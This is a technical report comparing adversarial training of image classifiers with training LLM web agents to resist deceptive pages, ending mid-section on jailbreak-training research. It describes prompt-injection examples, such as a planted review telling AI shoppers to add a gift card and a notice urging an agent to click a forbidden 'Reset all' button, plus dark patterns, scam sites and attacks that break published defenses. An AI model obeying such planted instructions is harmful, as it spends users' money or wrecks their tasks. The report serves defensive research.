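# What adversarial training of image classifiers teaches about training language-model web agents against deceptive pages

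## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and web agents

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack procedure produces inputs meant to make the model fail, and the model learns to get them right. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "panda" or "ostrich", and have measured its successes and failures closely since 2014. A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and submitting forms, usually to do a task for a person. Developers now train web agents in a similar way, with one model writing hostile page content while the agent learns to finish its task anyway.

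Research on adversarial training of image classifiers is a natural place to look for problems that may also arise with web agents. But some of the classifiers' problems may have come from properties of images that web pages don't share.

### Fooling a picture classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a photograph. AlexNet, a leading network of the time, correctly labelled the original pictures shown in the paper, but labelled them as ostriches after changes too small for a person to notice.

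The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each colour value in the photograph by about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. GoogLeNet, the network they tested, had labelled the original a panda, but it labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

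Such a small change works because the attacker chooses its direction. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that pushes the total the wrong way, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks behave enough like this simple sum for the same thing to happen. Random noise isn't aimed in this way. In one comparison on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise about sixteen times as large as their adversarial changes, which left the digits hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of the noisy digits right but none of the adversarial examples.

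Many of these examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so an attacker does not always need access to the target model. Theorists still study the phenomenon, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Researchers need to limit what the attacker may do, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing the panda picture with a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation set is the collection of all changes an attacker may make to a given input. For pictures, the usual limit is a cap, ε, on the change to each colour value. With a cap of 8/255, a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale may become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker may change every value in the picture at once. In symbols, the attacker replaces the picture x with x + δ, where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. Other limits are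 possible, such as small rotations, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right choice depends on the domain.

The cap rests on the assumption that changes this small do not alter what the picture shows, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A slightly altered picture of a panda, for example, still shows a panda. The trainer therefore knows the right label for every altered copy without asking anyone, which makes it easy to produce millions of training attacks.

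The perturbation set is one part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can change, know and aim for. An attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one, such as "gibbon" for the panda. The attacker may have the network's full parameters or only be able to submit pictures and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, because developers cannot count on keeping that secret. They also insist that developers state the threat model for a defense, since otherwise no experiment could disprove the claim that it works.

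Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. As of April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Changes that a person would barely see therefore made this model misclassify about another fifth of the pictures.

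Classifiers without adversarial training do far worse on adversarial examples. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network mislabelled 89.4% of them. After adversarial training, which continually generated new examples against the current version of the network, the error rate fell to 17.9%, though the researchers tested the network with the same kind of attack they had trained it on.

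Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attacker. A fixed attacker uses the same attacks against every defense, while an adaptive attacker studies the finished defense and designs or adjusts the attack against it. Because nobody can try every alteration in a perturbation set, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. For example, the second-ranked entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard suite of attacks, which would have put it first, but 73.10% when testers used an attack that worked around the operation its designers had added.

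Two percentage points is a mild correction. For language models the gap has been enormous. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome it wanted.)

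### What a web agent sees and does

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy an electric kettle for under £40 and have it sent to my home." The agent searches, follows a result and opens the page of a shop it has never encountered.

The agent's input at that point depends on the software around the model, but the designs are similar. In *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's address, and a list of the page's text and controls, with a number identifying each control. *ANGLER* (2026) adds a reminder of the task and of the agent's previous action. *SCUBA* (2025), a test of agents on office software, includes a sample list in which entry 4 is a button marked "Favorites list" and entry 15 is a search box. On the kettle page, entry 12 might be the price, £34, and entry 15 a button marked "Add to basket".

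The agent then chooses an action, such as clicking entry 15. The browser carries it out and sends the agent the resulting page. The cycle repeats until the agent sends the user a closing message or runs out of steps. ANGLER has only ten types of action, including clicking, typing, scrolling and stopping.

In their survey of 78 papers, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every page the agent reads share a single context window. Labels mark where one ends and the next begins, but the model processes all of it as one continuous text. A sentence written by a stranger on a web page can therefore influence the agent in much the same way as a sentence from its user.

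The agent can't simply disregard what strangers write, because the page also holds the values and controls that the task requires (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *AdvSim2Real*). The kettle's price, the delivery charge and the only button that will buy it are all on the page. Some defenses do try to keep page content out of the agent's decisions, but this limits the tasks the agent can do. Of the 41 defenses that Wang and colleagues collected, 34 could not support tasks in which the agent's next step properly depends on what it has just read.

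Clean accuracy in image classification roughly corresponds to a web agent's task completion on clean pages, and robust accuracy to its task completion under attack. In the threat model of Hashmi and colleagues, the attacker is a page author who can add one notice to a page during each task. The attacker sees the current page and the agent's chosen action but cannot change the user's request or the agent's parameters. After adversarial training, their agent completed 81.33% of 150 form-filling tasks on clean pages and 57.48% when the adversaries from its own training planted instructions. A model that simulates websites generated the pages, and another model judged whether the agent had succeeded.

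Task completion and attack success are separate measurements for an agent. If an agent asked to buy a kettle gives up whenever a page looks odd, attacks fail, but the user may not get the kettle. Over-refusal means declining or abandoning a legitimate task because it looks suspicious. An agent that never bought anything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of hostile pages, so Wu and colleagues included 53 honest websites alongside their 363 fraudulent ones.

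### Three things a hostile page can contain

The kettle page can go wrong in at least three ways, and they call for different things from the agent.

The attacker may plant a line on the page, perhaps in a customer review, telling AI shopping assistants that they must add a £50 gift card to the order before checkout. This is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content an agent reads are meant to override what its user asked. The kettle may be genuine, and the shop may not know the line is there. The agent should treat the review only as a review, ignore the instruction in it and buy the kettle. Hashmi and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which planted instructions at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases.

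Or the shop may design its page to mislead. There is no planted instruction, but at checkout a £9 warranty and express delivery are already ticked, and the option to remove them sits in small grey type. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, describe a flower shop that works the same way, with the dearest bouquet and premium shipping selected in advance. They sort dark patterns into six kinds:

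- sneaking in extra costs or products, as the kettle shop does
- false urgency, such as a countdown timer
- misdirection through wording or visual emphasis
- invented signs of popularity
- obstruction, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel
- forced action, such as making an account in order to buy

They define a dark pattern as a deliberate part of the interface, which excludes clumsy design and outside threats such as phishing. The user's task also remains possible in their tests, so a careful agent can untick the boxes and still buy the kettle for £34.

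On the pages that Cuvin and colleagues built, dark patterns worked on between 60% and 79% of attempts by agents from 2025, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. When the researchers removed the patterns from the same pages, no agent made the unwanted choice and nearly all finished the task, so the patterns caused the unwanted choices. *SusBench* (2025), which added dark patterns to real consumer websites, found that preselection, such as a pre-ticked box, was among the three types that most often deceived both people and agents.

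In the third version of the page, every button does what its label says and the checkout adds nothing, but the shop has no kettles. It has copied its trust seals from other sites and made up its reviews, and it asks for payment by bank transfer to a private individual. This is an ordinary scam that relies on false claims. Wu and colleagues document a real one from 2026, in which a sponsored search result led to a fake branch of the supermarket chain ALDI. The site displayed seals that no organisation had issued and offered a television that the real ALDI does not sell.

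Here the agent can cause the harm by doing exactly what its user asked. Instead of buying the kettle, it should stop and tell the user why. Wu and colleagues tested six models, mostly the lighter ones in their makers' ranges, which completed the payment or other harmful step on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. The researchers made sure that each site showed at least one sign of fraud before that step, but a real scam may show none until the parcel fails to arrive.

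These rates do not rank the three dangers, because they come from different agents and different definitions of success. A single page can also combine dangers. The fake ALDI shop, for example, also used false scarcity counters, which are a dark pattern. In this report, a "deceptive page" is any page that misleads through false claims or design, whether or not it also contains planted instructions.

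### When a lesson from images carries over

Nasr and colleagues regard prompt injection as the same problem that researchers had already studied for a decade in image classifiers and elsewhere. That is a good reason to expect the old lessons to hold, but each one still needs its own evidence. Nasr and colleagues also note that automated search can find attacks on image classifiers with little compute and far better than any person could, but that skilled people still routinely beat automated methods at attacking language models as of late 2025.

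Each lesson therefore needs to be tested separately, by asking whether the mechanism that caused the effect in classifiers is also present in agents, and whether anyone has measured the effect in agents. A similar result is not enough to show a shared mechanism, because a classifier and an agent might both get worse at ordinary work after adversarial training for unrelated reasons. The measurements have to come from agents that read outside content and act on it. Results from chatbots that only answer questions are suggestive at best.

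The test has three possible results:

- Measured in agents: the mechanism is present, and experiments on agents have found the effect.
- Plausible but unmeasured: the mechanism appears to be present, but nobody has run an experiment on agents that would reveal the effect.
- Inapplicable: the lesson depends on something that agents or web pages do not have.

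## How attacks are generated and learned from in both settings

In adversarial training, the attack generator is the procedure or model that produces attacks on the model being trained. After each set of attacks, the trainer adjusts the model, and the generator then attacks the adjusted model. Image classifiers and web agents are both trained this way, but the two settings differ greatly in how the generator works and in how to decide whether the model got an attacked input right.

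### The objective for image classifiers

A classifier's answers depend on its parameters, θ, which are millions of adjustable numbers. For a picture x with the correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident in the right label and large when it is confident in a wrong one. Ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over the training pictures.

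Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose a different average to minimise. For every picture, they took the loss on the worst version that the attacker could make of it:

min over θ of the average, over pictures (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is an alteration and S is the perturbation set, such as all alterations that change no colour value by more than 8/255. The attacker looks for the most damaging alteration in S, which is the maximum inside the brackets, and the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low under that alteration, which is the minimum outside. Researchers call the whole expression the min-max objective.

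The objective covers a whole set of attacks instead of a list of known ones. If the loss is low for the worst alteration in S, it is low for every alteration in S, including those nobody has thought of yet. But nobody can be certain of finding the worst alteration for a real network. Trainers use the most damaging one a search finds, so the defense depends on how good the search is.

### Searching for the worst alteration

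A model with three inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose it multiplies its inputs by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5 and adds the results. A positive total means "panda" and a negative total means "gibbon". For the input (0.6, 0.3, 0.6), the total is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.3, so the model outputs "panda" with a margin of 0.3.

Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. To lower the total, the attacker decreases the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and increases the second, which has a negative weight. The total falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.05, and the label changes to "gibbon". Of the eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.1, only this one changes the label.

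The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does the same thing to a network. It relies on the gradient, a list with one entry for each colour value in the picture, giving how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. FGSM moves every value by the full cap ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

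On the three-input model, FGSM finds exactly the change described above, and no permitted change raises the loss more. On a network, FGSM only approximates the worst change, because the gradient describes the loss very close to the starting picture and the loss may behave differently a little further away. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, explains that attacks using only the gradient often succeed because networks are roughly linear around a typical picture. The review also reports a few directions in which the loss curves sharply.

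Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles the curves by taking several small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. It starts from a random point within the cap. After each step, it resets any colour value that has moved too far from the original picture to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 with a cap of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A colour value that is 100 in the original picture might start at 105 and move to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108.

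To test how close PGD comes to the worst alteration, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test pictures. The searches ended at widely separated alterations, but these had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, but accepted that much worse alterations might still exist in isolated spots that gradients do not lead to.

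This is fairly good evidence for images when the attacker can make only small changes to them. Developers of web agents would like similar evidence but don't have it.

### Updating the classifier

Once the search has produced an attacked picture, the trainer treats it as an ordinary training example that keeps its original label. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes the loop as two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

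x† = the picture within ε of x that has the highest loss L(θₜ, x†, y)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − λ × (the average of ∇θL(θₜ, x†, y) over a batch of pictures)

The attack generator solves the first equation approximately, using FGSM or PGD. In the second equation, ∇θL is the gradient with respect to the parameters rather than the image, and λ sets the size of the update. The subscript t counts updates, so the next attack targets the new parameters θₜ₊₁.

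In one such update, the three-input model trains on the attacked input (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), with the correct label still "panda". For a linear model with a standard loss, the update adds some multiple of the attacked input to the weights. If the multiple is a quarter, the weights become 1.125, −1.9 and 0.625. The original input now has a margin of 0.48, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.1 × (1.125 + 1.9 + 0.625) = 0.365, so the answer stays "panda" for any change within the cap.

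In this update, the trainer holds the attacked picture fixed while changing the parameters, although the worst alteration would change with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, but they found that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

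Trainers also choose how many unaltered pictures to include. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked pictures equal weight, while Mądry and colleagues replaced every picture with its attacked version. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that searching for each attack in ten steps makes a training step take nine times as much compute as a normal one.

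### Results on CIFAR-10

With ordinary training, the network that Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD (the attack it had trained on) and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A published version of the network later scored 44.04% on the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses a stronger suite of attacks. The leaderboard also lists a network with ordinary training, which gets 94.78% of clean pictures right and none of the attacked ones.

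Network size mattered a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer to every picture, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. They attribute this to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated to keep a whole neighbourhood of each picture on the correct side than to separate only the pictures themselves.

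These figures are now out of date. The top network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Its training uses the same min-max objective and a ten-step version of PGD, with a loss that balances clean and attacked images. Most of the 2017 training loop is therefore still in use, with much more data and computing power.

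### One round of adversarial training for a web agent

AdvSim2Real (Hashmi et al., released October 2026) applies the alternation to web agents. Other systems also train an attacker and an agent together, and GPT-Red does so on a much larger scale. Unusually, AdvSim2Real also generates new tasks to suit the agent's current ability.

The system consists of five language models. The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. A task writer (the "curriculum") and an attacker start as copies of the same model and learn separately. Two larger models stay fixed throughout. One simulates websites, and the other judges whether the agent completed its task.

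The simulator predicts the next page from the pages so far and the agent's latest action. *WebWorld* (2026) describes the family of simulators it belongs to, which were trained on more than a million interactions on the open web. Training on real sites is slow and can do harm, and someone has to build a working site for each new task. A simulator can generate pages for any task the task writer invents and insert whatever text an attacker specifies, within limits.

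Training has two stages of three rounds each. The first stage contains no attacks and is meant only to make the agent more capable. The task writer proposes tasks, each with a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts every task several times. The task writer's reward is highest for tasks that the agent completes half of the time. If p is the share of successful attempts, the basic reward is 1 − 2 × |p − ½|. With six attempts, this reward is 1 for three successes, one third for five, and 0 for six. A small penalty discourages near-copies of the same task. The agent then practises on new tasks from the improved task writer, and training makes the actions in its better-than-average attempts more likely.

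The second stage adds the attacker and freezes the task writer. One round goes like this:

1. The task writer proposes tasks, and the agent attempts them without interference. Tasks that the agent completes at least half of the time go forward, and the system saves several runs of each.
2. The attacker reads the goal and the starting page. It writes one injection, such as a notice telling the agent to press a particular button, and picks the step at which the notice should appear.
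3. The system replays each saved run up to that step. The simulator produces the next page with the notice in it, and the agent carries on from there.
4. The judge reads each complete run and decides whether the agent achieved the original goal. The attacker earns credit for a "success flip", which is a run that succeeded without the notice and fails with it.
5. After the attacker has learned from these rewards, it writes a new set of attacks. The agent trains on a mixture that aims for 50% new attacks, 25% attacks from earlier rounds and 25% clean tasks.

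The success flip gives the attacker no reward when the agent would have failed anyway. Suppose the agent succeeded in four of six saved runs, and three of those four fail once the notice appears. The two runs that had already failed are ignored, so the attacker's reward is 3/4, less a penalty if it keeps proposing similar notices. The notice must also have appeared on the simulated page, since otherwise the attacker could be rewarded for failures that happened by chance.

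The agent scores +1 for a run that the judge accepts and −1 for one that it rejects. If the attacker specified a target action and the agent failed the task without taking that action, the score is 0. The mixture includes old attacks so that the agent does not forget how to handle them. The system stores only the attacks, and the agent does a new run against them each time.

One example shows the intended effect. During a form-filling task, a notice appeared with an instruction to click "Reset all", a button the task forbade. The untrained agent clicked it and failed. The trained agent completed the form without clicking the button, although the notice was visible during five of its actions.

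### What AdvSim2Real achieved

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agents on 150 form-filling tasks not used in training. They used the three versions of the attacker saved after the three adversarial rounds, plus Kimi-K3, a frontier model that had no part in training. At test time, each attacker could watch the run and choose when to insert its one notice. They also trained a separate agent without the capability stage. The table shows the share of tasks the judge counted as complete, with results for the three learned attackers averaged.

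| Training the agent received | No attack | Learned attackers | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| Capability only | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested |
| Adversarial only | 76.67% | 57.04% | not tested |
| Capability, then adversarial | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

Full training improved completion both with and without attacks, so it did not show the drop in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues saw. But about two thirds of the improvement against the learned attackers, 6.27 of 9.41 points, came before the agent encountered any injections. An agent that is better at filling in forms will also complete more of them under attack, so a higher score under attack is not enough to show that it has learned to resist attacks.

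The gap between the clean and attacked scores is more informative. It was 26.8 points for the untrained agent and 25.0 after capability training, but only 19.6 for the agent with adversarial training alone. Practice against attacks seems to have taught that agent something beyond general competence. I would not rely too heavily on this comparison, though, because the two training routes used different amounts of computation and the researchers trained each agent only once. The 0.44-point difference between the two final scores under attack could easily be random variation.

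The adversarial stage helped less against each successive version of the attacker. Compared with the agent that had only capability training, the fully trained agent gained 5.78 points against the first version, 2.54 against the second and 1.11 against the third.

Kimi-K3 was far more damaging than any attacker from the training loop. Full training raised the agent's task completion rate against Kimi-K3 by 7.72 percentage points, and capability training plus one adversarial round had already raised it by 6.67. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the capability-only agent against Kimi-K3, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from adversarial training. Even after full training, the agent's completion rate was about 51 percentage points lower with Kimi-K3 present than without it.

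### How far the scores can be trusted

Every score under attack comes from one model judging events that another model simulated. The researchers did not test any agent from the adversarial stage in a real browser. They did test the untrained agent and the capability-trained agent in one, without attacks, where a program could check the submitted form exactly. Success rose from 25.56% before capability training to 44.44% after it, so the improvement was real. However, the judge's scores for the same two agents in the simulator were much higher, at 74.89% and 79.33%.

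The difference has several possible causes, which the experiment does not separate. The simulator tolerated malformed actions that the browser rejected, and it could display a value that the agent had never entered. The judge was also too lenient. It accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that failed the exact check, though it never rejected one that passed. During training, it approved two runs that submitted 10,102 and 8,862 when the correct figure was 21,042. On tasks that asked for the cheapest option meeting every condition, no agent ever passed the exact check in the browser, while the judge accepted 40% to 58% of the simulated attempts.

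When an attack is injected, the simulator may soften or drop a notice that would look implausible on the page, or remove a button that the task needs. Nobody checked that each task was still possible after the injection. In 13.4% of the cases where an attack appeared to turn success into failure, the agent took the same actions with and without the attack, and only its closing message differed. In one such case, the simulator responded to the final click with a notice that the submission was blocked, and the agent reported this to the user, which is hard to call a failure to resist manipulation.

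The scores against the learned attackers also include many runs in which the attacker never requested an injection. Among runs with a request, the fully trained agent completed 49.45% and the untrained agent 41.75%, both lower than the headline figures.

### Comparing the two loops part by part

| Part of the loop | Image classifier with PGD | Web agent in AdvSim2Real |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Gradient search, run afresh on each picture | Language model that learns from rewards |
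| Permitted attack | A small change to each colour value | One notice per run, in free text |
| Attacker's feedback | The gradient at every step | The share of successful runs that now fail |
| Correct answer | The original picture's label | A judge's verdict on the whole run |
| Model update | Lower the loss on each attacked picture | Favour the better runs at each task |

Gradient search works on pictures because a colour value, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount, and the effect on the loss is easy to calculate. In AdvSim2Real, the verdict on a notice also depends on a simulator, several further actions by the agent, and a judge. The attacker therefore has to write a whole notice, wait for the result and learn from it. It can only discover attacks that it tries, and a learned attacker may end up repeating a few of them.

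Both models scored lower against other attacks than against those used in their training, and the web agent's drop was much larger. The CIFAR-10 network from 2017 scored 50.0% against its training attack and about 44% against the much stronger suite on RobustBench, a drop of about six points. The fully trained web agent scored 57.48% against the attackers from its own training and 30.72% against Kimi-K3, a drop of almost 27 points, even though Kimi-K3 was also limited to one notice. Part of that drop arose because Kimi-K3 requested an injection in at least 95% of runs, compared with 67% to 81% for the learned attackers, and the simulator was much more likely to display the wording Kimi-K3 requested. Still, the training attackers were clearly far from the worst case that the min-max objective calls for.

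The two settings also place different kinds of limits on the attacker. For image classifiers, a cap of 8/255 defines exactly which images are allowed, and projection enforces it at every step. AdvSim2Real limits the number of notices and the length of the attacker's reply, but two notices of the same length can differ completely in what they ask for and how convincing they are. The range of acceptable attacks therefore depends partly on what the simulator treats as plausible, which can't be written down as a set S.

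Even for pictures, the known label is not always right. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Judging a web agent is harder because the verdict covers a long series of actions and the judge reads the same hostile text as the agent. If the judge wrongly passes a bad run, the agent is rewarded for it and the attacker gets no credit for a good attack. AdvSim2Real has a stated goal to judge against, but that helps less when the question is whether a shop is honest.

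The known label also makes every successful attack useful for training. When an attack fools a classifier, the loss is high, and the label determines which way to adjust the parameters. The agent in AdvSim2Real learns only from differences in score between its runs at the same task. If a notice defeats it in the same way every time, all the runs get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. This was already common without attacks. In one early update, every run got the same score in 178 of 300 groups of runs. The strongest attacks, which are the most valuable in the min-max objective, could therefore teach a web agent the least.

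## Weak, repetitive or recognisable training attacks

A model can do well against its training attacks because it has become robust or because the attacks are poor. The loss is equally low in both cases, so the trainer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers described three ways that poor attacks produce image classifiers that only look robust. Related problems have since appeared in language models, though most of the evidence comes from chatbots.

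### Label leaking

ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 categories. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on it using FGSM attacks. The network classified 76.6% of clean pictures correctly and 86.2% to 88.7% of pictures attacked with FGSM, depending on the size of the cap, so the attack wasn't making the pictures harder to classify.

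They think the attack revealed the correct label to the network. FGSM uses that label to decide which way to move each colour value, and a single step makes a simple, regular change. The network could learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it, an effect they named label leaking.

The leak disappeared with a one-step attack that doesn't need the correct label. It pushes the picture towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this attack got 77.3% of clean pictures right and 72.0% to 73.4% of attacked ones. The leak also disappeared with attacks that take several steps, presumably because their results are harder to predict.

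The explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect for attacks made without the true labels. It suggests that one-step training can make the loss so curved that a full step in the gradient's direction lowers the loss instead of raising it. The attack would then help the network without revealing the true label.

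Mild label leaking is easy to miss. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the handwritten-digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 and found label leaking there too, on up to 79 of 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because the attack still caused far more errors than the leaking prevented.

Fixing the leak did not make the ImageNet network robust either. When Kurakin and colleagues applied the least-likely-label attack in repeated small steps, changing each pixel by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

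### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training can fail like this. A network can reach a low loss under a one-step attack either by becoming robust or by making its loss curve sharply around each training picture. In the second case, called gradient masking, the gradient no longer points towards the damaging alterations, so the attack stops finding them even though they still exist.

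Tramèr and colleagues tested the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-label attack. It mislabelled 22.0% of clean pictures and only 26.6% of pictures under its training attack, so it seemed robust. When they moved each picture a small random distance before calculating the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step was more effective than one that followed the network's own gradient.

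Attacks calculated on other networks also fooled the adversarially trained network more often than the training attack did, with error rates of about 36%, even though an attacker working that way knows less about the target. Attacks calculated on the adversarially trained network had also become weaker against other networks. They caused errors on 31.1% of pictures against an undefended network of a newer design, compared with 39.2% for attacks calculated on an ordinary network of the same design as the trained one. Part of the apparent improvement in the defense therefore came from the attack becoming weaker.

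To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, which the network in training couldn't influence. The worst error rate under attacks borrowed from unfamiliar networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error rate on clean pictures rose by about two points. The network was still vulnerable to multi-step attacks by someone with full access to it. They credited most of the improvement to separating the attacks from the network, and only a little to the extra variety. They also warned that a trained attack generator, the kind web agents now train against, might need careful tuning because either the generator or the classifier could overpower the other.

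A developer can also build masking into a defense, for instance by adding an operation that has no usable gradient or by transforming the input at random. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking. The paper's attacks broke six of them completely and one partially, and left five with accuracy of 5% or less. One of the two defenses that did not rely on masking was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy.

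Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one
- an attacker without access to the network does better than one with access
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed
- raising the cap, or removing it, does not raise the attack's success as it should

All of these show that the attack is missing weaknesses that another search could find.

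### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2020, most researchers had given up on FGSM for training. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that it could work if each attack started from a random point within the cap instead of from the original picture. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255 and tested them against a strong version of PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

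| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which training goes well for a while and then accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collapse often takes less than one epoch, or one pass through the training images. In a run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it came at around epoch 13, and accuracy under FGSM jumped at the same time.

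Clean accuracy doesn't fall during the collapse. A trainer who watched only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack would mistake the collapse for an improvement. Wong and colleagues caught it by running PGD on a small batch of training pictures during training, and they used this check to produce the early-stopped network in the table.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, while Wong and colleagues emphasise that the attack is too narrow. A full FGSM step from the original picture moves nearly every colour value by exactly 8/255, up or down, so the network never trains on the smaller changes in between. Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a collapsed network, whose accuracy was high for FGSM steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a milder version in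 2016 and drew the cap at random for each picture. Teymourian and colleagues also vary the step size as part of their proposed remedy. As an early warning, they add a measure that compares the gradients at the two ends of each step. In one run, this measure began to drop about 50 batches before the collapse became visible.

Wong and colleagues concluded that training attacks don't have to be strong if they cover the whole range of permitted changes. Their table mostly supports this. Seven-step PGD was about five points better than the best one-step method, but took 69 minutes to train instead of 12. Covering the range is easy for images, because picking a random number for each colour value is enough, but for text someone first has to define the range.

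### Attackers that repeat themselves

The attacker in AdvSim2Real never uses the agent's gradient, so gradient masking in the strict sense can't occur. But the attacker learns only from what works on that agent, so it could get worse while the agent's scores improve.

The gap between Kimi-K3 and the loop's own attackers resembles one of Athalye's warning signs. It also gives a rough check on whether training merely weakened those attackers, because the gap should then have grown. It was about 25 percentage points for the untrained agent and 27 for the fully trained one, so the loop's own attackers seem to have been weak from the start.

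The evidence from chatbots is clearer. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request, and another to refuse them. They define two ways such training goes wrong.

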